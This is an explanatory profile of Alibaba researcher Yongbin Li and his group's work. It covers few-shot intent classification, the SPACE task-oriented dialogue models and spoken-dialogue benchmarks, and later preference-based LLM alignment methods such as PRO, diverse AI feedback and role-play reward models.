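# Yongbin Li: from conversational AI at Alibaba's DAMO Academy to alignment research at Tongyi Lab

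## Education, roles at Alibaba and collaborators

Yongbin Li (李永彬) is a computer scientist who has worked on language technology at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, since at least 2019. Li began at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, working on dialogue systems, the software behind customer-service bots and office assistants. Li's group later turned to large language models at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, focusing on how to train them on human preferences and how to supervise a model that is stronger than its supervisor.

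A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and is then usually trained further to follow instructions. Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses broad data. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. Alignment means training a model to behave as people intend, which in the papers from Li's group includes both following preferences and avoiding harm.

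On a personal homepage, Li mentions graduating from Tsinghua University in Beijing and working at "Alibaba Tongyi", but gives no degree, subject, graduation year or job title. The year Li joined Alibaba is also unclear. A post on Alibaba Cloud's website, signed "Li Yongbin (Shuide)", introduces Li as a "senior algorithm expert" in DAMO Academy's Alime Conversational AI team. This is the only job title that Alibaba has attached to Li's name. The post is undated but is probably from about 2019, because Li discusses in it a text classifier that the group published that year.

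### Dialogue systems at DAMO Academy

DAMO Academy succeeded an earlier Alibaba research unit called iDST, according to SCAI's *QI Yuan (Alan)* (2023), a short biography of one of iDST's founders. DAMO's conversational AI team did research and built products for Alibaba to sell. Li's post is about one of these products, Dialog Studio, a platform that developers at other companies could use to build their own bots.

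Li's opening example is an assistant that schedules a meeting. It asks the user for the day and the participants, looks up everyone's calendar, suggests another time if somebody is busy, asks how long the meeting will last and what it is about, and sends the invitations once the user confirms. This is task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps a user complete a task. Nearly every industry has such tasks, and Alibaba could not write a bot for each one. Dialog Studio instead let developers draw a conversation as a flowchart with three kinds of node, which Alibaba Cloud's *What is Dialog Studio?* still lists as the platform's basic elements. A trigger node starts the process, a function node runs code, and a reply node answers the user. In a weather query, one function node fetches the forecast from the meteorological service and a second makes it readable.

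The research problem was getting a new bot to understand its users. Li explained that a few phrasings of any request, such as "issue an invoice", are very common, while many others may appear only once or twice in 100,000 samples. Rules and similarity matching handle the common phrasings. The rare ones need a classifier, and a good one needs a lot of labelled data, but a new customer typically supplied between a dozen and several dozen examples. Li said that this gave accuracy a little above 70%, when the product needed more than 90%.

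The team's solution was the induction network, the classifier that helps to date the post. It has three layers. The first encodes each example sentence as a vector, the second combines the vectors for each class into one, and the third scores how closely a new sentence relates to each class. Li reported that the network had the best results at the time on academic datasets for learning from few examples, and that the team had already built it into Alibaba's products.

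Li also described work in progress on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. The team trained its dialogue manager with a simulated user. One part of the simulator imitated human behaviour, another introduced errors of understanding, and a third, the reward model, supplied the reward. Models that score another model's output became far more important in the group's later work on LLMs.

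Some of the uses Li listed were everyday tasks. In Zhejiang province, someone whose car was blocked in could call the 114 hotline and have the system phone the other driver. Merchants on Alibaba's shopping sites used the platform to handle invoices and address changes during the Double 11 sales. It also ran attendance and personnel services for companies on DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app.

### The move to Tongyi Lab

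In late 2022 Alibaba merged DAMO's language and vision teams into its cloud division and created Tongyi Lab. That date comes from the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), on the engineer Lin Junyang, and may also be wrong, since the digest misdates Lin's resignation in two places. Tongyi Lab became the home of Qwen, Alibaba's main family of LLMs, and by early 2026 the lab reported to Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, according to TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026).

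Nobody has published the date when Li's team moved from DAMO Academy to Tongyi Lab. Two of the group's 2026 papers still link to a code repository called DAMO-ConvAI.

Li's homepage describes Li's job as applying language models to products and does not mention Qwen, but two of Li's collaborators appear to have joined the Qwen team. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) identifies Yu Bowen as the head of Qwen's post-training until March 2026, and Hui Binyuan as a Qwen coding researcher who left in January 2026. In Western name order, these appear to be Bowen Yu and Binyuan Hui, who wrote many papers with Li between 2021 and 2024.

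Alibaba then reorganised its AI divisions several times in a few months. 正见TrueView's *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) lists a new business group called ATH in March, an upgrade of the Tongyi large-model unit in April and another merger in June. On June 8, Alibaba combined the Tongyi unit with a second laboratory to form a division called Token Foundry, and Zhou became the company's chief scientist, with a new research institute to set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026). Chen's *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (2026) reports that the new division put chief executive Eddie Wu at the centre of Alibaba's AI strategy. By September, the Qwen LLM project was part of Token Foundry under Liu Dayiheng, according to 沈's *站上云栖大会主论坛的年轻人* (2026).

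It is unclear how these changes affected Li. The newest item on Li's homepage dates from February 2025, well before any of them. The best later evidence is 13 papers from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, listed on the ACL Anthology's author page for *Yongbin Li*. They show that the group was active and still releasing code through Alibaba. But conference papers describe work from months earlier, so it remains uncertain whether Li was still at Tongyi Lab, or at whatever had replaced it, in late 2026.

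### Products

Li reports being responsible for applying language technology in four Alibaba products. The Chinese text on Li's homepage is more exact than the English and describes the role as being responsible for the products' large-model technology, which is narrower than running the products as businesses.

Tongyi Xiaomi is a customer-service agent and the closest of the four to the bots of the DAMO years. Tongyi Xingchen is a role-play product that creates characters to talk to, digital doubles of real people and other "digital humans". Tongyi Tingwu helps with audio and video at work and in study, such as recorded meetings and lectures. Tongyi Lingma helps programmers write code. According to its official product page, 阿里云's *通义灵码*, it completes single lines and whole functions, answers technical questions and helps with error messages. The page also describes an agent mode that breaks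 a programming task into steps, searches the project, edits files and runs commands in the terminal.

Li calls Xiaomi the market leader in China and Lingma the coding assistant with the most users there, but gives no figures or dates. The connection between the products and research is easier to confirm. Li co-authored *Alibaba LingmaAgent*, a 2025 paper on automatically resolving reported software faults, and several of the group's 2026 ACL papers are about role-playing models, the technology Xingchen needs.

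### Publications, reviewing and namesakes

Li reports more than 90 papers at leading conferences since 2020. Li's news items list ten papers accepted at one conference in October 2022, ten at another in May 2023, and 17 submissions to ACL 2025.

Li's group won best paper at a 2023 workshop of SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research, for a paper on conversational agents that reason over images as well as text. Reviewers at COLING 2022, a computational linguistics conference, recommended two of the group's papers for its best-paper award, including one on SPACE-2, the second of the group's SPACE dialogue models. Li does not present these recommendations as awards. BIRD-SQL, a test of how well LLMs turn questions into database queries, was a "spotlight" paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Li has also served as an area chair, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions,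 for the conferences ACL, NAACL and WSDM.

Anyone checking these numbers in an online bibliography will find papers by other people named Yongbin Li. The editors of dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, warn that its *Yongbin Li* page is "just a disambiguation page" and not one person's record. It lists Alibaba's papers alongside work on worm genetics, the decoding of radio signals and the detection of lung nodules. The aggregator csauthors.net combines the Alibaba researcher and a biologist at Capital Normal University in Beijing in a single *Yongbin Li* entry, with at least 163 publications. That total is a poor measure of Li's output because it includes the biologist's datasets and often counts the preprint and conference version of a paper separately. The names of regular Alibaba co-authors are a better guide to which papers belong to this Li.

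### Co-authors and the order of names

Li works with the same colleagues year after year, and most of them work on only one or two subjects. The dates below come from Li's homepage, dblp and the ACL Anthology, and some of these collaborations may have started earlier.

| Co-author | Papers with Li | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Jian Sun | 2019–2022, and a survey in 2024 | Text classification, dialogue, database queries |
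| Luo Si | 2021–2022 | Dialogue, database queries |
| Fei Huang | 2021–2026 | Almost all of the group's subjects |
| Binhua Li | 2019–2026 | Text classification and database queries, later code |
| Min Yang | 2022–2026 | Dialogue pre-training, later reward models and code agents |
| Yuchuan Wu | 2022–2026 | Spoken dialogue, later role-play |
| Haiyang Yu | 2022–2026 | Dialogue over documents, preference training, agents |
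| Hao Lang | 2024–2026 | Unfamiliar inputs, reward learning, supervision of stronger models |

Jian Sun and Luo Si rarely appear as Li's co-authors after 2022, around when Alibaba moved the language teams out of DAMO. Fei Huang co-wrote 17 of the 20 conference papers that dblp records for Li's Alibaba work in 2025. The group looks more like several small teams, each with its own regular members and Li in common, than one team working on one problem. Hao Lang's team is the smallest and the most relevant to AI safety. Lang, Huang and Li wrote the group's two papers on supervising stronger models with no other co-authors.

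Li's position in author lists has also changed. In the papers from 2019 to 2021 that Li chose for the homepage, Li is always listed between the first and last authors, and Jian Sun is listed last on the 2019 paper about the induction network. Since 2022 Li has usually been listed last, including on 11 of those 20 conference papers in 2025 and 8 of the 13 ACL papers in 2026.

Machine learning papers normally list the people who did most of the hands-on work first and the person who led the group or supervised the project last. Li's move to the end of the list therefore fits a promotion from team member to team leader, although no published job title confirms one. But authors apply this custom loosely, and a last author may have proposed the idea and rewritten the paper line by line, or just provided the computers and read a draft. The label "corresponding author" is no more informative, since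 it identifies the person who answers questions about the paper, who is often the supervisor and sometimes a student.

Li's homepage marks Wanwei He and Yinpei Dai as equal contributors to all three SPACE papers, along with Binyuan Hui on the second. Among the journal and conference papers dblp lists from 2024 to 2026, every one with Yongbin Li as first author is by a different person with the same name. Li had 13 papers at a single conference and can hardly have run most of the experiments personally. Li more likely contributed by choosing problems, hiring and supervising, but the author lists don't show which ideas were Li's. Credit for the results belongs to the groups that wrote the papers.

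## The SPACE models for task-oriented dialogue

The shortage of labelled examples for new bots was a particular problem for whole conversations, because someone has to label each turn with what the user wanted, which details they gave and what kind of reply the agent made. Between 2019 and 2022, Li's group worked on this by training models on conversations from elsewhere, so that each new bot would need fewer examples of its own.

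### Induction Networks

The group's early answer was the induction network, the classifier that Alibaba built into its bots to recognise intents (things a user might want, such as an invoice). In *Induction Networks for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2019) trained it on many small practice problems. Each problem gave the network five or ten labelled sentences for each of a few randomly chosen intents, and the network had to sort other sentences among those intents. Because the intents kept changing, the network learned to compare sentences with examples instead of memorising a fixed list, so it could handle new intents without further training.

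The main idea was in the second layer, which combines the examples of each intent. A plain average gives an oddly worded sentence as much weight as a typical one. The induction network starts with equal weights and, over three rounds, increases the weight of the examples that agree with the combined vector.

Given five examples of each of five unfamiliar intents, the network chose the correct intent 87.2% of the time on requests logged by a commercial bot platform, compared with 84.6% for SNAIL, the best competing model. Geng and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes or replaces a component to measure its contribution, on a second dataset of Amazon reviews. Weighting the examples clearly helped, but the particular method mattered much less. Replacing the weighting procedure with a plain sum cut accuracy from 85.63% to 83.07%, while replacing it with attention, a more common way of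 learning weights, cut it only to 85.15%.

*A Neural Few-Shot Text Classification Reality Check* (2021) argued that methods like this needed testing against simple baselines because the encoders that turn sentences into vectors had changed so much. The new encoders were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. The group kept working on intents and later reused a 2022 detection method in its alignment research, but its largest dialogue project was pre-training transformers.

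### SPACE-1: learning what kind of reply to make

Language models pre-trained on ordinary text do less well on conversation, so by 2021 several groups were training them further on dialogues. In *GALAXY*, He, Dai and colleagues (2021) argued that these models still lacked explicit knowledge of dialogue policy, the part of a system that decides what its next reply should do, such as ask, confirm or inform. Their model, which Li calls SPACE-1, learned policy during pre-training.

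It did so using dialogue acts, which are labels for what a reply does. Existing datasets labelled acts in incompatible ways, so the group drew up a common list of 20, including "request", "offer" and "notify_failure", and converted eight datasets to it. This gave about 976,000 labelled utterances. The group also gathered 35 million unlabelled ones from 14 sources, from online forums to customer-service logs. Training on both a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one is called semi-supervised learning.

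On labelled conversations the model had to tell the real reply from a random one, write the reply word by word, and predict its dialogue acts from the conversation so far. A further task, consistency, needs no labels, so the group used it on the unlabelled conversations too. The model processes the same conversation twice while dropout, a standard technique, switches off random parts of the network. Each pass gives a probability for each of the 20 acts, and training penalises any difference between the two sets of probabilities. For an unlabelled conversation, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

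L = L_selection + L_generation + g × L_consistency

The consistency term measures how far apart two probability distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the model spreads its probability over many acts, a sign that the conversation doesn't fit the list. A customer's request to return an item got a gate value of 0.91, while the remark "one word : justice" got 0.19.

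The main test was MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. Its combined score, which can exceed 100, is (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU. Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers a suitable hotel or train, Success is the percentage in which it answers every request for information, and BLEU measures how closely its wording matches the human agent's.

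SPACE-1 scored 110.35 on MultiWOZ 2.0, against 105.05 for UBAR, the best earlier model. It scored 110.76 against 105.25 on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version, and 107.45 against 104.95 on In-Car, a set of conversations with an in-car assistant. About two-thirds of the gain on MultiWOZ 2.0 came from BLEU. Success rose from 80.7% to 85.3%, while Inform fell by a point. The low-data results are closer to the group's practical problem. After fine-tuning on only 400 conversations, SPACE-1 reached 67.4% Success, compared with 63.5% for its best rival, PPTOD.

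In the ablations, the act labels and the consistency task worked well only together. Pre-training on the same conversations without either gave a combined score of 106.79. Act labels alone raised this to 107.27. The consistency task alone lowered it to 103.27, because a model can make its two predictions agree by giving the same answer to everything. Using both gave a score of 108.11, and the gate added the final 2.24 points.

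### SPACE-2: dialogues that are partly alike

*SPACE-2* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2022) turned from choosing replies to understanding users. It used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar examples similar vectors and to push the vectors of different examples apart. The usual version treats any two examples as either the same or different, so a request for a cheap hotel in the north and one for an expensive hotel there would count as different, even though they differ only in price.

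SPACE-2 instead arranges the labels of each example in a tree with four levels: domain, intent, slot and value. A slot is a detail the system needs, such as the area, and its value is what the user said. The trees for the two hotel requests share a domain (hotel), an intent (inform) and both slots (price and area), and differ in one value. To compare them, the group used Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

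J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The hotel requests score 1 for their domains but 1/3 for their values, since they share only "north" out of "north", "cheap" and "expensive". The group made ten such comparisons, one for each level and six for paths through the tree, such as intent–slot–value. The average for the hotel requests is about 0.73. The better version of SPACE-2 keeps the ten scores separate, so training can treat two requests as similar in one respect and different in another.

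The labelled data came from 32 datasets with 3.4 million turns, and the unlabelled data from 21 more with 19.6 million. An unlabelled conversation has no tree, so its only match is the same conversation passed through the model a second time under dropout. The training objective is the sum of three losses: a contrastive loss on the labelled data, another on the unlabelled data, and a loss for filling in hidden stretches of text.

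SPACE-2 averaged 88.10 on DialoGLUE, a benchmark that combines seven datasets for dialogue understanding, compared with 86.89 for the previous best model. The gap was wider with only ten training examples per category, at 77.98 against 73.80. Some of the improvement came from the new data. When the group trained a version of ConvBERT, an older dialogue model, on the same conversations, it scored 87.42, and 76.51 with ten examples per category. That leaves 0.68 and 1.47 points for the training method.

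In the ablations, treating all the data as unlabelled lowered the full-data average the most, by 0.77 points. Replacing the tree scores with ordinary same-or-different matching lowered it by 0.53, and leaving out the unlabelled data lowered it by 0.33.

### SPACE-3: one model for the whole exchange

*SPACE-3* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022) appeared at the SIGIR conference in July 2022, before SPACE-2. It combines understanding, policy and generation in a single 12-layer transformer. Its four modules share the same parameters but differ in which parts of the input they can use.

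Suppose a user has asked for a cheap hotel in the north and now adds that it must have parking. The encoder processes the whole conversation, with markers for who spoke and in which turn. The understanding module appends five tokens, called prompts, and the vector at the last one represents the user's request. In a booking system, the fine-tuned model also writes out the dialogue state, a list of slots and values (cheap, north, parking) that other software uses to search the hotel database. The policy module appends five more prompts and produces a vector representing the meaning of the coming reply, perhaps a question about the length of the stay. The generation module then writes the reply word by word. If the reply includes a hotel's name, the model writes a placeholder for it, which software fills in.

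The policy vector needs something to aim at. During pre-training the human agent's real reply is available, so the understanding module converts it into a vector as well, and training reduces the squared distance between the two:

L_policy = ‖h_policy − h_reply‖²

This teaches policy without the dialogue-act labels that SPACE-1 needed. The other four losses train the model to fill in hidden text, perform a contrastive task like that of SPACE-2, predict which words an utterance contains regardless of order, and generate the reply. The contrastive task compares label trees by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, instead of by Jaccard similarity. The training data was the same as for SPACE-2.

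The table compares SPACE-3 with the best models published by other groups at the time. It also compares SPACE-3 with the group's earlier results or with those of SPACE-2, which came out at nearly the same time. The first three benchmarks measure accuracy in recognising intents. MultiWOZ 2.2 measures joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns in which every slot in the dialogue state is correct. The last four use combined scores.

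| Benchmark | Best outside model | SPACE-3 | SPACE-1 or SPACE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 94.16 | 94.94 | 94.77 (SPACE-2) |
| CLINC150 | 97.34 | 97.89 | 97.80 (SPACE-2) |
| HWU64 | 93.03 | 94.14 | 94.33 (SPACE-2) |
| MultiWOZ 2.2 | 57.26 | 57.50 | – |
| CamRest676 | 115.65 | 116.67 | – |
| In-Car | 104.95 | 107.13 | 107.45 (SPACE-1) |
| MultiWOZ 2.0 | 107.04 | 110.95 | 110.35 (SPACE-1) |
| MultiWOZ 2.1 | 106.22 | 110.76 | 110.76 (SPACE-1) |

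SPACE-3 beat the outside models on all eight benchmarks, though by only 0.24 points on MultiWOZ 2.2. Li and his colleagues left SPACE-1 out of their comparison, although it had already matched SPACE-3 on MultiWOZ 2.1 and scored slightly higher on In-Car. SPACE-3 was an advance more because one pre-trained model could do all these tasks than because it raised scores.

Removing the policy loss again did the most harm to performance on complete conversations. It lowered the combined score on MultiWOZ 2.0 by 4.21 points, compared with 3.05 for the contrastive loss, 2.40 for hidden text and 1.49 for word prediction. In one test conversation, SPACE-3 and the competing model MTTOD both tracked the user's needs correctly, but MTTOD twice offered to make a booking at the wrong moment and the conversation failed.

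### What the written benchmarks missed

People in MultiWOZ type complete sentences, unlike callers to a service line. To measure the difference, the group built the *SpokenWOZ* benchmark (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023), recruiting 250 people to play customers and agents over the phone and recording 5,700 conversations that lasted 249 hours. Callers gave long ID numbers in pieces and corrected a digit halfway through, and speech recognition garbled names. Some requests needed a little reasoning, such as a booking for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which means five people.

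SPACE-3 did far worse on the SpokenWOZ calls than on written conversations. Combined with a slot-filling method called TripPy, it had reached 57.5% joint goal accuracy on written conversations, but the same combination got 16.24% on SpokenWOZ. Letting SPACE-3 write out the dialogue state itself raised this to 22.73%, and adding the audio raised it to 25.65%. The combined score for full conversations fell from 110.95 to 79.84. The best system, which also used the audio, completed the user's request in only 52.1% of conversations.

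LLMs were no better at that point. ChatGPT, with no training on the task, tracked the dialogue state correctly in 13.75% of turns and completed 13.8% of requests. But when Si and colleagues supplied the correct dialogue state and database results, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, reached 56.9% Success, close to SPACE-3's 57.6%. The LLMs' main weakness was keeping track of what the caller had asked for.

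### After general-purpose LLMs

That weakness shrank quickly. Sedláček, Yusuf and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs*, connected a speech encoder to Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose LLM, and reached 42.17% on SpokenWOZ. The highest score Lee and Pfister (2026) list in *AVERT* is 45.52%, also from a system built on a nine-billion-parameter model. The newer systems benefit from a scoring rule that allows small misspellings of names, but this explains little of the gain, since it added only one to two points to Lee and Pfister's own base models.

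Specialised models stayed ahead of LLMs for longer on written conversations. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) lists a combined score of 100.2 for SPACE-1 on MultiWOZ 2.2 and between 85 and 87 for three earlier LLM systems. Most of SPACE-1's lead over the GPT-3.5 system came from BLEU, 19.6 against 9.2, and BLEU penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. SPACE-1 used only 295 different words in the test, while a system built on Qwen2.5-7B used 902. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) found that ChatGPT, given a description of the task but no training data for it, was competitive on Inform and Success with models fine-tuned on more than 8,000 conversations.

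Fine-tuned LLMs then overtook the specialised models. *ESAinsTOD* (Teng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLM, on about 472,000 turns of dialogue and beat the previous best models on CamRest676, In-Car and MultiWOZ. SPACE-3 had needed pre-training on almost 23 million turns. Teng and colleagues also argued that SPACE-type models adapt poorly to services with different databases and functions, which is a problem for a company with many customers. Their model receives a description of each service along with its instructions.

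The case for detailed labels has weakened too. *Evaluating and Enhancing Out-of-Domain Generalization of Task-Oriented Dialog Systems for Task Completion* (2025) found that models trained only on the conversation history completed tasks better than models trained with labels for every turn. This suggests that newer systems can do without much of the labelling that SPACE-1 and SPACE-2 relied on, though it doesn't overturn the group's ablations, because the models tested were not SPACE models. An LLM can now handle a hotel booking with no dialogue training. The agent tested in *The Behavior Gap* (2025) had only instructions and a set of tools, including one to find hotels and another to book them.

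Tests of service bots have also changed. MultiWOZ and SpokenWOZ score a system against recorded conversations, so a bad reply never changes what the customer does next. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) explains that in τ-bench, a newer customer-service test, an agent has to follow business rules and take actions that change a company's records. The final state of the database helps determine whether the agent succeeded. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), traditional benchmarks treat the user as a passive source of information, while in τ²-bench the user can also act, so the agent may have to guide a customer through a repair. Both tests use only text, but *τ-Voice* (2026) extends them to live speech, where the agent also has to handle interruptions and decide when to talk.

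## Preference training and the move to LLM alignment

The SPACE models learned from recorded conversations to reply as a human agent had. From 2023, Li's group increasingly trained LLMs on judgements about which answers are better. In June 2023 the group posted a paper on learning from ranked answers, and that October it posted one on combining different kinds of feedback. Abstracts on the ACL Anthology's *Yongbin Li* page show the same ideas applied to complicated instructions and long social conversations in 2025, and to role-play in 2025 and 2026. The Chinese text on Li's homepage now lists reward models and alignment through reinforcement learning among Li's research interests.

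Alignment in these papers means both following preferences and preventing harm, though the group worked mostly on preferences. The two 2023 papers cite harmful and misleading output as their motivation, but most of their experiments measure how much a judge likes an answer. The role-play papers are almost entirely about preferences. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, the group also presented interpretability research on which internal components help a model refuse harmful requests.

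### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

This work started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune an LLM on good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the LLM writes many new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

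Reward models usually learn from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that people prefer A is:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for each pair of answers is −log P, where P is the predicted probability that the answer people chose is preferred. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 12 and 11. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct.

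*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of the formula. The formula can't represent a tie, and it compresses every quality of an answer into one number, so safety has to be traded against helpfulness. Reward models trained this way also tend to give longer answers higher scores.

### Preference Ranking Optimization

RLHF is complicated and can be unstable, so by 2023 several groups were training LLMs on preferences directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of responses. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed training on rankings of any number of responses.

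In Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), an answer's score r is the average log-probability that the LLM itself gives to the answer's tokens. For three answers, ranked from best to worst, the ranking loss is:

L = −log [e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃)] − log [e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃)]

The first term compares the best answer with the other two, and the second compares those two with each other. A longer list adds more terms of the same kind, and a list of two has a single term, the Bradley–Terry loss.

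Suppose the three values of e^r, which are the model's typical probabilities per token, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two fractions are then 0.5 and 0.6, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. If the model swapped the values for the second and third answers, the first fraction would still be 0.5, but the second would fall to 0.4 and the loss would rise to 1.61. Only the second term penalizes this mistake, since the first term is 0.69 in both cases.

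The full objective adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer, which keeps the text fluent:

L_PRO = L + β × L_SFT

The weight β is 0.05 × (n − 1)² for a list of n answers, which gives 0.2 for three answers. The group also scored the quality of the answers with a separate reward model and weakened the contrast between answers with similar scores.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. To make lists of three, they added a reply from Alpaca, a small open model, or from ChatGPT. A reward model then put each list in order, so no human ranked the longer lists. A second reward model scored the results out of 100:

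| Training data | Fine-tuning on best answer | RLHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 48.93 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| With an Alpaca reply | 57.66 | 57.28 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| With a ChatGPT reply | 63.83 | 58.65 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO scored clearly higher than DPO on the original pairs and when a ChatGPT reply was added. In the second case, it came close to ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. DPO did slightly better when the added reply came from Alpaca. The quality of the added reply made a large difference, but ranking the lower answers, the method's central idea, contributed little, at least for lists of three. When the group removed every term of the ranking loss after the first, PRO's score fell only from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca's replies and from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT's.

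Most of PRO's advantage on the original pairs came from the harmlessness prompts, where it scored 62.96 against DPO's 54.43. DPO did better on one of the three sets of helpfulness prompts. Song and colleagues suggested that harmlessness is easier to learn because it is mainly a matter of expression and politeness, while helpfulness requires knowledge. Politeness is a narrow kind of harm prevention, since a polite reply can still contain dangerous instructions.

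Other researchers have kept working with ranked lists. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) borrowed a measure of ranking quality from information retrieval and reported better results than earlier methods based on pairs or lists. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) still cites PRO.

### Diverse AI Feedback

A preference shows which answer is better but not how to improve it. In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined preferences with critiques and refinements. An open model, Vicuna-7B, answered 30,000 problems, split equally among question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For a critique, GPT-3.5 suggested improvements and Vicuna revised its answer. For a refinement, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer. For a preference, Vicuna wrote two answers and GPT-3.5 picked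 one. Each procedure produces a better and a worse answer, so the group could train on all three kinds of feedback as pairs.

The group chose the type of feedback for each problem by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about its answer. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives each token a typical probability of one half, and 4 if that probability is one quarter. The group sorted the problems by perplexity and divided them into equal thirds. The third with the lowest perplexity received critiques, the middle third received refinements, and the third with the highest perplexity received preferences.

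Yu and colleagues justified this order with information gain. A pair of answers is most useful when the current model can't tell which is better but an ideally trained model could. The group measured this as a difference in entropy:

IG = H(current model) − H(ideal model), where H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of choosing the first answer over the second. For the current model, the group divided the probability the model gives the first answer by the total it gives both. For the ideal model, they did the same division after multiplying each answer's probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score from a reward model and β controls how strongly that score counts.

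A current model split 50:50 between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If the ideal model would choose one answer 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.47 bits and the pair is worth the difference, 0.53 bits. If the answers are equally good, the ideal model is also split 50:50 and the pair is worth 0.

On 500 trial problems, critiques were slightly more informative than the other types of feedback at low uncertainty, because Vicuna's first answer and its revision were hard to tell apart. Refinements were most informative at medium uncertainty, where the ideal model more clearly favoured one answer. Preferences were most informative at high uncertainty, probably because Vicuna's two attempts differed more. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had already matched feedback to difficulty in the same way before this analysis, in *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, drawing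 on Lev Vygotsky's theory of how students learn from tasks they can do alone, with help, or not at all.

The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of models that the group trained with DPO.

| Feedback | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 3.26 | 3.08 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Critiques only | 3.83 | 3.54 | 3.67 | 3.68 |
| Refinements only | 3.95 | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.60 |
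| Preferences only | 3.70 | 3.52 | 4.11 | 3.78 |
| One kind at random | 3.88 | 3.49 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.59 |
| Matched to uncertainty | 4.17 | 3.99 | 4.32 | 4.16 |

Matching the kind of feedback to each problem's uncertainty worked better than using all three kinds for every problem, which took three times as much data. Reversing the order, with preferences for the least uncertain problems and critiques for the most uncertain, lowered the average score from an outside reward model from 1.010 to 0.665.

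Six language researchers also compared the matched model with the preference-only one. They preferred the matched model in 55.4% of question-answering examples and the preference-only model in 21.0%. The figures were 55.8% and 11.8% for dialogue, and 43.1% and 25.4% for summarisation. The matched model's advantage was smaller with RLHF instead of DPO. It won 33.8% of those comparisons overall and lost 17.9%, and nearly half were tied.

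### Why role-play is hard to reward

A fictional character's reply can't be tested like a program, by running it to see whether it works. This matters for a product like Tongyi Xingchen, Alibaba's role-play service. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of three LLMs playing Sasuke Uchiha, from the series *Naruto*, in the same scene. Their replies differ, and it is hard to say which is best. A judge has to know the character, follow the scene and weigh accuracy against charm. Expert judgements are expensive, and they are noisy because taste varies.

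The Bradley–Terry loss treats a clear winner and a near-tie in the same way, so a reward model can end up learning the noise. Act-Adaptive Margin adds a margin, M, to adjust how far apart the two scores should be:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − M)

In the ChARM version, M is the fine-tuning loss on the rejected reply minus the loss on the reply that the annotators chose. A low loss means that the model is likely to write that reply, so M is large when the model is much more likely to write the chosen reply than the rejected one.

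Suppose the chosen reply scores one point more than the rejected one. When M is 0, the loss is 0.31, as in the ordinary formula. When M is 1, the loss rises to 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart. When M is −1, it falls to 0.13, and training barely changes them. Doubtful pairs then have less influence, and nobody has to label the size of each gap. But a model that judges replies poorly may also discount the labels that could correct it. Partly for this reason, the group kept training the reward model to write in character while it learned to score.

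*APLOT*, a paper by Zhuo Li and colleagues in a different group, also uses an adaptive margin, but it directs training towards the harder pairs. That makes sense when a hard pair has a right answer, but in role-play the choice may just be a matter of taste.

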